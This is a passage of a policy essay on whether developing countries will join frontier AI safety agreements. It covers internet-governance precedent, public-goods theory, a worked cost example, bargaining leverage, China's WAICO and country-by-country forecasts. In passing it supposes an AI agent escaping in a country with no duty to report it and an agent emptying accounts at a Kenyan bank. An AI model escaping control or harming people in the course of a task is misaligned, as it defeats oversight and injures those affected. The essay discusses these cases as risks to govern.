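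The US Commerce Department's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. Governments now advise ICANN through a committee in which no government has a special position, though the organisation is still subject to US law. In 2022 Ukraine asked it to withdraw Russia's domains, and it refused, saying it had to stay neutral. In 2026 the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to the models of Anthropic, a company that, unlike ICANN, had no duty of neutrality.

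### The twenty-year review

Governments reviewed the Tunis outcome at the UN in December 2025. The French domain registry Afnic reports that delegations kept rejecting drafts, the fourth only days before the deadline, until the General Assembly's president stepped in. They adopted a text on 17 December without a vote. The text made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, and set the next review for 2035.

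Governments invited the ITU to set up an internal task force of UN agencies on financing, which will report in 2027 (ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*). At a side event on financing, Yu Ping Chan of the UN Development Programme brought up the Digital Solidarity Fund while explaining that some mechanisms had succeeded and others had not (IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World*, 2026). An African speaker there backed the task force. Kamau reports that African governments welcomed the whole outcome (*U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration*), so evidently not all of them saw it as a defeat.

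### Talk instead of power and money?

| What many developing countries wanted | What Tunis gave them in 2005 | Where it stood in December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An end to Washington's special role | A promise of "enhanced cooperation" | Contract over since 2016 |
| A UN body with authority over internet policy | A forum without oversight powers | The forum made permanent |
| New public money | A welcome for a voluntary fund | Fund closed since 2009, task force to report in 2027 |
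| Lower connection charges | A request that the ITU study them urgently | No binding rule on charges |

This complaint fits the record on money best. Governments studied how to finance digital development before Tunis and will be studying it again 22 years later. The record on power is more mixed. The United States gave up its contract, but it set the condition that kept other governments from taking its place, and developing countries did not win the change through UN votes.

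Yet most people got online without the fund. The ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, told the Dubai conference that 4.5 billion people were still offline. By the 2025 review, speakers put the number without meaningful access at 2.2 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. The two measures differ slightly, but the number fell by about half, and most of the investment came from phone companies seeking a profit. The people still offline are mostly those least profitable to serve, so the case for public money is stronger now than in 2005.

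At the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, Raman Jit Singh Chima of APC (2026) reminded governments that they were still trying to get digital governance right when they came under pressure to design rules for AI. A government that remembers the Tunis summit has reason to ask what a new forum can decide and who will pay for it.

### Sovereignty and speech

Some governments clearly used the language of sovereignty to seek control over what people read and write. Several sponsors of the Russia-led draft already filtered the internet heavily, and their definition of spam could have covered almost any email. EDRi thought even the milder articles on security and spam that entered the treaty could help legitimize limits on free speech and privacy. Tunisia, which hosted the 2005 summit, had jailed the lawyer Mohammed Abbou that year over articles he published online.

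The argument continues. Before the 2025 review, a telecoms group of Russia and other former Soviet states cited the Tunis Agenda in support of stronger government authority over the internet, according to CircleID's *RCC Pushes for State-Led Internet Governance Ahead of WSIS+20 Review*. Developing countries had valued the phrase about sovereign rights for reasons of equality, but it was also useful to governments with other aims.

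This is poor evidence about the 77 states that voted for the access clause. The treaty excludes the content of communications, and Iran's delegate, speaking for Asia-Pacific governments, read out the wording that delegates adopted. Lebanon's delegate argued hard for the right of access and also wanted governments not to interfere with content. South Africa's delegate said that developing countries were "just recipients and consumers" in the existing internet model, and Congo's foreign minister made a similar point about AI to the Security Council in 2026.

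Some supporters saw the clause as a response to sanctions. Access Now, another digital-rights group, traced similar wording to a failed Cuban proposal against American sanctions. EDRi noted the argument that the clause could force companies to serve countries they wanted to avoid. In effect, its supporters were asking for an unconditional supply assurance, which the United States was unlikely to accept regardless of its views on human rights.

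Sudan makes it hard to sort governments into those that wanted access and those that wanted control. It co-sponsored the Russia-led draft, and its delegate also pleaded for the access clause on behalf of "the weak". American sanctions restricted Sudanese people's use of online services, and their own government censored them. India is also hard to classify, because it has backed shared governance since 2015 but still orders more internet shutdowns than any other democracy.

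## Does frontier AI safety need their participation, and what can they bargain with?

At the 2012 treaty talks in Dubai, African governments won their vote on access to international networks, but the United States did not join the treaty. A majority of states could similarly vote for rules on frontier AI without changing anything in the laboratories that train the models. Developing countries can ask for more when others need them to take part, and that need varies by safety problem.

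### Whose action matters?

Protection from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's, so every government has a reason to let others do the work. Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort decides the result. The research project AI Impacts (2016) reprinted his table and applied it to superintelligent AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar categories to AI safety in general.

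| Type of problem | Barrett's example | A counterpart in frontier AI | Who has to act | Hard to enforce? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual restraint | Nuclear non-proliferation | Limiting the largest training runs | Every state that could exceed the limit | Yes |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Stopping misuse of a dangerous model that anyone can download | Every state | Usually |
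| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable way to control AI | One capable state or firm | Not normally |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | A common format for incident reports | Enough states to make it the norm | No |

Very few states could exceed a limit on the largest training runs. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a projection that the costliest runs would reach $1 billion by 2027, and the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. Chesterman writes that a few firms control the main chokepoints, from chips and cloud services to model release. Kenya has no training runs that large, so its signature would add almost no direct restraint. India's signature would matter more if India built the frontier models it wants.

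Barrett argues that one country will probably pay for a single best effort, a public good that one country can supply alone, if its own benefit is greater than the total cost. The polio vaccine met this condition because the United States had so much to gain, but vaccines for tropical diseases mostly did not. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett quotes a finding that in 2000 a tenth of research money went to the nine-tenths of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

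AI defences could follow the same pattern. Other countries can invent tools that find and repair software flaws without Kenya's help, but Kenya would still need someone to use them on software that only Kenyans run. The tools' owners may also be reluctant to share them. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety methods also make models more capable, so a state that shares them may be helping a rival.

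### The case for a small club

Barrett argues that countries keep an agreement only if the punishment for cheating is both severe and credible. Suppose the United States and China would each rather both limit training than neither, but would most like the other to limit it alone. They agree that each will comply only as long as the other does. Each can credibly threaten to resume training if the other cheats, because being the only one to limit training is its worst outcome.

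Punishing a country that cheats on an agreement gets harder as more members join. If one of fifty countries cheats, the other 49 can punish it by dropping their own restraint, but they would lose the protection they had built up. Barrett's example is the Kyoto Protocol, which other countries went ahead with after the United States refused to take part. This enforcement problem is the best argument for keeping a limit on training runs among a few states. A small group could also negotiate faster and leave out countries with nothing to limit. Anomaly (2009), reviewing one of Barrett's books, makes that last point about climate change, where Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter.

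A club would still have to verify that its members complied. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls monitoring data centres' electricity use an indirect signal at best, and lists sovereignty and verification as obstacles to controlling compute. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects instead to "small cliques" that write exclusive access standards, and calls for the UN's scientific panel to take a guiding and coordinating role. That objection is mainly about fairness, and an unfair club could still prevent a catastrophe.

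### The American refusal

For now, the small club lacks its most important member, the United States. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that his adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that he saw no grounds for a pause or for new global structures.

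Ahead of this month's G20 summit in Miami, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington also plans to press members not to create AI oversight bodies. Britain hopes the G20 will agree to its Manchester Compact next year.

China's stated position is different. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi Jinping's. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses oversight, because nobody is about to ask Beijing to accept inspectors.

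The American refusal also raises doubts about the two-country bargain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that a developer who holds back while rivals advance risks being eliminated, which makes voluntary restraint fragile. The second is that the race leaves every participant worse off than restraint would. Trump seems to reject the second claim. If he means it, a promise of Chinese restraint would not persuade him, because he would rather race than have both sides stop.

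The US refusal has limits. Washington endorsed voluntary texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, and Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some security threats. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's models more abruptly than any international body has proposed. It objects to sharing control, and a later president might see that differently.

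### The case for nearly everyone

Open-weight models make more countries important to frontier AI safety. The best ones trail the closed frontier by four to ten months, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may soon be available to anyone with rented chips. An attacker could then work from any country. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak in one place threatens the rest.

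The history of disease control suggests that solving a weakest-link problem requires states that can carry out a treaty as well as sign it. In Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, Barrett points out that the last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, when the country had a government able to help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today. Low-income countries have hardly any cyber incident response teams, so a treaty that all of them had signed would still leave most of the security gaps open. Anomaly concludes that rich countries have a selfish reason to help build up weaker states.

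The other argument for wide membership is that members could be required to report incidents. When SARS broke out in 2002, China concealed it and the disease reached other continents within weeks. According to Barrett, China broke no rule, because the international health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI agent that escapes in a country with no duty to report it could do similar damage before anyone else knew.

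Even if nearly every country joined a safety agreement, open-weight models would still not be safe. An attacker could live in a member country, and one person with a downloaded copy can evade even a competent police force. It would be much more effective for the few developers who train the most capable models to withhold the dangerous ones, which would again make the problem one of mutual restraint among Chinese and American firms. But countries that rely on open models would then lose access to new ones without having a say in the decision. A small group may be able to manage without these countries' help while doing them considerable harm, so they have a strong claim to be consulted but little power to insist on it.

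### What would joining cost? A worked example

An example shows why a government might want a safety regime and still refuse to join it. The example's 4 per cent gain from AI is the IMF staff's high-adoption estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa, and all its other figures are illustrative.

Suppose a country's output is $100 billion a year and would stay there without AI. AI raises it by 4 per cent over ten years in equal steps, so the gain is $0.4 billion in the first year, $0.8 billion in the second and $4 billion in the tenth. If joining the regime delays these gains by two years, the country loses $0.4 billion in the first year and $0.8 billion in each of the next nine, or $7.6 billion over the ten years.

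If the regime made an AI catastrophe costing the country ten years of output one percentage point less likely, it would also cut the country's expected loss by $10 billion. The country's own membership would account for only $0.5 billion of that, and the rest would come from what other states do.

This country is better off joining the regime than having no regime at all, because it would gain $10 billion of protection and lose $7.6 billion of output. But if the others are going ahead anyway, it can stay out and get $9.5 billion of protection without losing any output. Joining would then add $0.5 billion of protection and cost $7.6 billion, so it would make sense only if the government received about $7.1 billion in transfers or faced a penalty of that size for staying out.

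The result depends on what the members have to do. The table gives the country's net gain over ten years, in billions of dollars, compared with having no regime.

| | Only members get AI two years late | Every country gets AI two years late | The rules bind frontier developers and delay nothing the country uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It joins | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| It stays out | 9.5 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
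| Gain from joining | −7.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column could describe a duty to keep out every model that has not passed an approved test, if the tests were slow. The second column describes a slowdown at the frontier. That would delay tools in every country, so this country would not avoid the delay by staying out. Its government might argue against the slowdown and then reasonably sign up once it was happening.

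The country has no frontier developer to regulate under the third kind of rule, and its farmers and clinics would keep using the models they have. Joining would require a small office and some reports. At $10 million a year, these would cost $0.1 billion over the decade, well below the $0.5 billion the country gains. Rules of this kind would cost most developing countries almost nothing, though this is not true of India.

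If AI adds only 0.4 per cent, the IMF staff's estimate under today's conditions, the delay costs $0.76 billion and the gap shrinks to $0.26 billion. The government's view of the danger would have to change a great deal to narrow the gap as much. If the country's share of the protection stays at a twentieth, the regime would have to cut the chance of that disaster by about 15 percentage points for joining to be worth the cost. But if the regime would collapse without this country, the choice is between $2.4 billion and nothing, and it should join. Very few developing countries are in that position.

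### What can they withhold?

A threat works if carrying it out would hurt the other side and the government making it could withstand the consequences. The sources of leverage that developing countries claim vary widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

DR Congo and South Africa linked AI to critical minerals in September, although the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote contain no threat to withhold them. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports for months and then imposed quotas, which shows it can restrict supply. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries and metal alloys, and Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the ore. An embargo would hurt Chinese battery makers well before it affected American AI labs. Similarly, most of South Africa's platinum-group metals go to industries that have little to do with AI.

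China has stronger mineral leverage. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and its export limits in 2025 helped it win relief from some American technology controls. Its leverage came more from refining than from ore, which is one reason to take South Africa's request for domestic processing seriously. Developing that processing would take years, but a producer that wants something sooner can trade its minerals for a private deal through Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition. Such a deal would not help the other members of the G77.

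A government that can offer sites and electricity for data centres has some bargaining power before construction, when it can set conditions, and more afterwards, when the company can't move the buildings. But a company that expects trouble will build elsewhere, and it has many places to choose from. Okolo and Raji cite a figure that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. A government can credibly refuse data centres where local people support the refusal, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy already lists the threat to water supplies among the risks of AI. Refusing would give governments more power if grid shortages slowed building in rich countries. For now, Malaysia and the Gulf states have some of this leverage and most of Africa has almost none.

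Large markets are the strongest of these bargaining assets. India was one of TikTok's largest markets when it banned the app and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, during a border conflict, and it has kept TikTok out since. In 2024 Brazil's supreme court blocked the social network X, which complied with the court's demands within about six weeks. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, so the company would take seriously a rule that models must pass Indian tests before sale. Okolo and Raji describe the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread abroad, and a few large developing countries might achieve a modest version of it.

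Shutting out a frontier model would hurt the country's own firms, especially its cyber defenders. Open-weight models would reduce that harm but not remove it. Smaller countries would need to act together, as they would to impose Mottley's condition of sale, and each would be tempted to let the supplier in while its neighbours kept it out.

Developing countries can easily withhold their votes at the UN, so the threat to do so is credible, but it doesn't worry Washington. Sponsors such as Britain, France, Finland and Norway do want a large majority, and Guterres needs one for his framework. Legitimacy works in much the same way. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew partly from a deliberate choice to seek wide participation before deep obligations, and a sponsor with that plan needs many signatures. But the sponsors who most want the G77's approval don't control the chips and models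 it wants in return.

Rivalry between the United States and China may give developing countries more leverage than any of these. Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), and then offered governments American technology. The offer included export finance, a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, and a scheme to include partner countries' own AI firms in the packages (Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026)). Helberg told a later summit in Washington that countries should seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

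China has its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined in July, according to AXR Lab's *The dark forest of AI cooperation* (2026). A government can credibly threaten to buy from the other side because it would still get a working product. This usually wins it chips, finance or a discount. Neither supplier has offered customers a vote on safety rules, and if a government plays them off against each other, both may relax their conditions to win the contract.

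### Is resistance a bargaining position?

Some of the resistance is probably bargaining. The government in the worked example would join for $7.1 billion, but it has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of delay and understate its worry about the danger. Public speeches that play down frontier risk are therefore weak evidence of what ministers believe. Earlier negotiations suggest that holding out can work. China and India got a fund before they joined the ozone treaty, and India got access to nuclear trade without joining the non-proliferation treaty. A small country that tried the same would more likely have been ignored.

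A government that is bargaining should make demands that others could meet. DR Congo's demand for a capacity-building fund, Bangladesh's request for affordable access, and Pakistan's demand that decisions on pacing go through open UN forums all qualify. If the sponsors met one of these demands and the government still refused, it was not bargaining over that demand. Nobody has made an offer yet, so this remains untested.

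India's claim to a right to build its own models looks more like a real goal than a bargaining position. India has refused to sign the nuclear non-proliferation treaty since the 1960s, and no combination of technology and promises has changed that. Milei's opposition to regulating AI in advance also seems sincere, since he is offering companies limited liability without asking other governments for anything.

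Bluffing is risky because a minister who tells voters that foreign safety rules are a plot to keep the country poor will find it awkward to sign them later, even on good terms. Nigeria's "paranoia" speech may cause this difficulty for Tinubu's officials, some of whom want inclusive rules. Tinubu also didn't say what he wanted in return for supporting a safety agreement, so its sponsors have nothing definite to offer him.

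## How are different groups of states likely to position themselves?

Governments that resist frontier AI safety commitments want different things in return, so no single offer is likely to win them all over. Four variables account for most of the difference. The first is whether a country builds its own large models, since only countries that do would have to obey limits on training. The second is how much it depends on foreign suppliers, since a cut-off would hurt dependent countries more. The third is its exposure to harm, which depends on how well it could absorb a cyberattack or a loss of export income. The fourth is its ties to Washington or Beijing, which affect which suppliers will deal with it and on what terms.

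In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) sort developing countries by their capabilities and what they want from AI rules. Most African Union members put development first, while the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN uses its own voluntary guidelines to balance competing outside rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek autonomy. Pacific and Caribbean islands work mostly through UN and regional bodies. Cai and Guan doubt that these countries will soon form a "third pole", because their capabilities differ too much, they depend on different suppliers, and they disagree about the purpose of AI rules. They instead expect loose coordination on particular issues, such as affordable compute, open models and local-language data.

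Cai and Guan examined about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and they admit that their capability rankings rest partly on estimates. But their forecast of a divided South is somewhat more credible because they work at Fudan University in Shanghai and wrote for China's World AI Conference, where a forecast of unity would have been welcome.

### China's double role

China still calls itself a developing country, though it said in September 2025 that it would stop seeking special treatment in new World Trade Organization talks. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat saying that China portrays itself as "speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind".

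On the four variables, China resembles the United States more than it resembles Kenya. Its companies train models close to the frontier and publish most of the best open-weight ones, so other countries depend on them. China and most of the G77 both want open models and looser American chip controls. Their interests overlap less on a slowdown, because China and the United States would be the two countries giving something up, and China might prefer to settle the terms with Washington alone.

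China's main institution for this diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more had joined by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China.

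| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined by early August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia, counting Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
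| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The agreement had 38 signatories by 9 November, when China announced that it was the first country to ratify it, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

Of the 37 countries in China's organisation in August, 29 belong to the G77, a little over a fifth of that group. India, Nigeria, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bangladesh, Barbados and DR Congo had not joined. ASEAN was split, with seven of its eleven members in the organisation. India's World notes that no strongly Western-aligned country has joined and none is likely to. But three members, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so joining does not mean rejecting the frontier safety agenda.

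Any state may join WAICO, which has a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities for it: capacity building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. None of these involves testing models, setting risk thresholds or reporting incidents, though the members intend, in broad terms, to mitigate risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonising technical standards among its functions, which could later lead to safety rules.

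Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), interprets WAICO's approach to safety as distributing capabilities to states that lack them. In *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), a Global Times commentary, two Chinese academics similarly argue that safety and ethics should be understood within a fuller picture of development. This position is close to India's at the UN, and it leaves out loss of control almost entirely.

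China works on frontier risk, but mostly through other channels. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the state testing institutes of Britain and others. They call its emergence pivotal for China's handling of frontier AI. Developers in China have also had to register public chatbots with the authorities since 2023. A WAICO member could therefore gain from Chinese safety expertise, but the organisation's priorities do not guarantee this.

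China's promises so far are modest. At the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). That is about eight places a year for each of the G77's 130 or so members. Eight trained officials would matter to a ministry that has none, though they could not run a testing laboratory. Xi also announced cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather-warning system. Blablová says little is known about WAICO's funding, and the organisation looks to her mostly like a framework for work China already does with individual countries. According to Asia Times, members are likely to judge WAICO by what it delivers.

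China's strongest offer is probably its AI models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the Shanghai conference opened. The economist Alicia García Herrero told CEIAS that the weak point is commercial, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights to earn more, countries that had built services on their models would have no new open versions to move to, and WAICO would lose much of its appeal.

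### The American offer

Washington offers other countries AI products rather than membership in an organization. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies help finance them. Tech Corps volunteers and Pax Silica supply-chain deals extend the same offer. For buyers that can pay, the American offer is technically better than China's, since the closed American models are ahead and American firms control far more compute.

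But the packages must comply with US export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. The terms also change with politics. In July, Washington relaxed its chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Blablová thinks such rapid changes make China look like the steadier partner. That is plausible for models a country has already downloaded, but access to a Chinese cloud service would depend on Beijing in much the same way.

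Most governments have not had to choose between WAICO and the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States but not China. Kenya belongs to both. When the network began in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was the only low- or middle-income country among its ten members. In February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, complained that it was still the only member from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Singapore, a wealthy G77 member, also belongs to the network.

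Either the United States or China could make its offer exclusive. The Emirati company G42 cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. If Washington asked governments to do the same, WAICO would probably lose some members and keep those that American companies are least interested in serving.

### What each group will probably accept

The table shows how each group is forecast to respond to the four requests through the end of 2027. High confidence means roughly a nine-in-ten chance that the overall pattern is right, medium about two in three, and low not much better than even. These forecasts are judgements based on the record so far, not on a model.

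| Group | Endorse human control of AI | Regulate at home | Accept limits on models and chips | Accept a slowdown | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Yes | Already does | Opposes American limits, keeps its own | Only jointly with the United States | Medium |
| India | Yes | Lightly, with its own tests | Only if it gets access itself | Only if it binds the leaders alone | High |
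| Brazil | Yes | Yes, on its own terms | No | Only if it binds the leaders alone | Medium |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes | As far as suppliers require | Yes, as favoured buyers | Only if Washington does | Medium |
| Nigeria | Yes, alongside development | A little | No | Unlikely to back it or block it | Medium |
| Argentina | Only in vague terms | No | Follows Washington | No | High until the 2027 election |
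| Barbados and other small exposed states | Yes | Liability and terms of sale | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes | Medium |
| DR Congo, Kenya and South Africa | Yes | Kenya most | In return for investment | Undecided | Low |
| Least developed countries | Yes, with the G77 | Only with outside money | Not on open models | With their regional groups | Medium |

India is the easiest to predict because its ambitions are expensive and public. Rai (2026) writes in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* that India wants to be "a developer, rule-shaper and norm-setter in its own right". Reliance Industries has announced $110 billion for AI infrastructure over seven years. India is still a long way from the frontier. The largest model it has trained from scratch, by the start-up Sarvam, has 105 billion parameters, about one twenty-seventh as many as Kimi K3. Parameter counts are a crude measure, but the two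 models are clearly not close. Some of the new infrastructure also comes through American partners, such as a data-centre project between the Tata Group and OpenAI. India therefore needs Washington's goodwill while it builds the capacity to depend on the US less, which helps explain why Indian experts sought a place in Washington's trusted tier after June. A second cut-off would speed up India's own programme. An AI attack on its payment system would probably strengthen its demand for testing and access to defensive models, but not persuade it to accept a cap.

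Brazil has fewer resources than India for building models and is more willing to adopt rules. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would regulate AI by level of risk. Brazil eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused the extra inspections, and it might treat an AI agreement the same way, accepting common duties but not new ones that fall mainly on late entrants. Its position is harder to forecast than India's because a new presidential term begins in January 2027.

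The Gulf monarchies have money and energy, and they buy most of their advanced chips from American companies. Cai and Guan group them with India because they seek autonomy, but their dependence is probably a better guide to how they will act. The Emirates gave up making nuclear fuel in 2009 to get American reactor cooperation, and they would probably accept strict rules on who may use their data centres to keep the chips coming. A slowdown in AI development would threaten the demand those data centres are meant to serve. The Gulf states would become harder to predict if Washington withdrew the chips after they had paid for the data centres.

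Nigeria and Argentina both put growth first, but Nigeria's position is much less firm. Its officials have asked for inclusive rules, and it has no frontier developer that a slowdown would restrain. A fund for AI adoption might win its support for safety testing abroad. Argentina's position depends on President Milei and his closeness to Washington, so it could change after the October 2027 presidential election. Nigeria also votes in early 2027, but AI is unlikely to decide either election.

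Barbados and similar states have the clearest interest in international rules, because they can neither build models nor defend themselves well against them. They would lose little from a slowdown. Cai and Guan warn that small island states need outside support most and could become locked in to foreign technology, money and regulation at once. This gives reason to doubt that they could hold firmly to a demand such as Mottley's condition of sale. If one supplier refused to sell and another offered free models without liability, some Caribbean governments would take the free ones. Dominica has joined WAICO, while Barbados had not by August.

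Countries with minerals or data-centre sites don't share a common position, because their ties to the United States and China differ. DR Congo signed a strategic partnership with the United States in December 2025 that covers minerals, and it stayed out of WAICO. South Africa joined WAICO a few months after Trump said he would not invite it to this month's G20 summit in Miami. Kenya works with both sides. All three want more of the processing, jobs or decisions at home, and each will probably accept the safety conditions attached to whichever investment it gets. Confidence about their positions is therefore low, since new American or Chinese investment could change them within months.

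The least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest and most vulnerable states, will mostly support G77 texts and say little else. Eleven of the 44 had joined WAICO by August. Cai and Guan think that strict rules could leave such countries paying for compliance while still relying on foreign cloud services and consultants. If a least developed country signed a safety text without money for staff, very little would change at home. Reliable funding, rather than any argument about catastrophic risk, is most likely to change these countries' positions.

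### An accident at home or another cut-off

People most often expect two shocks to change these positions, and the two would push in different directions. Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. But the September speeches from Nigeria, India and Bangladesh still led with development or access, so an accident at a distant company evidently didn't change their priorities.

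An accident or attack at home might lead a government to take up AI safety. Four years after the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, the country's science minister was co-leading the UN dialogue's work on safe AI. The attack can't be the whole explanation, since a Costa Rican diplomat had already presided over the talks on the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. Costa Rica tends to work through international rules and might have taken up AI safety anyway.

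The response to an accident would also depend on who caused it. If an American company's AI agent emptied accounts at a Kenyan bank, Kenya would probably demand compensation, as Mottley has. If criminals in Nairobi did it with a downloaded Chinese model, the obvious remedy would be limits on publishing weights, but those would take away Kenya's cheapest access to AI. Its government might well ask for better defences instead.

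Another cut-off would make governments less willing to accept any limits. India kept asking for common testing standards after the June cut-off but might not after a second one. More governments would turn to open-weight models and want a supply assurance before discussing anything else.

### Will coordination stay loose?

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, thinks WAICO could matter more than its vague programme suggests. In his CEIAS contribution, he argues that it can make China's state-centred approach seem normal without replacing other forums, because it would train officials and set standards, and its members would then promote the approach in more influential bodies. Blablová also expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao of Shanghai International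 Studies University compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China built ports and railways abroad. On this view, a bloc could form through infrastructure without any government announcing that it had joined.

That is possible for heavily dependent members such as Laos or Cambodia, but less likely for Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya, which have other suppliers and other forums. SESEC calls it an open question whether WAICO will allow real pluralism or lead to Chinese standards in practice. WAICO is too new for UN votes to settle the matter, but members voting with China on texts where their interests differ from China's, for example on free expression or duties for open-weight developers, would be strong evidence for Caster.

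Thigo told the February meeting that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". On this view, Britain, France and Japan are customers like Kenya and India, and could join them in a much wider coalition. The June cut-off supports his view, since it applied to allies too. Such a coalition could demand notice before a cut-off or the right to keep using a model already in service. It would probably split over money, because France would be a donor to any fund that Kenya drew on.

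Loose coordination is still the best forecast, though almost any outcome short of a bloc would fit it. Cai and Guan's examples are mainly declarations, such as a joint statement on digital infrastructure, AI and data by India, Brazil and South Africa. They concede that most of this work has not yet produced shared funds, joint purchasing or mutual recognition of standards. A fair test of the forecast is whether a group of developing countries achieves any of these by the end of 2027.

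Testing in local languages is the most promising area for cooperation. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research and civil-society groups launched in New Delhi in February, plans multilingual benchmarks and guidelines for public purchasing. Indian and Kenyan officials spoke at the launch, and frontier companies had just promised to support multilingual evaluation. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose centre is a founding partner, warned that several such networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that governments will share one set of language tests by the end of 2027. Joint purchasing seems less likely, at about one in five, because suppliers can offer each buyer a private discount. The chance that the G77 agrees a common position on capping frontier training is probably no better than one in ten.

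### Three meetings in 2027

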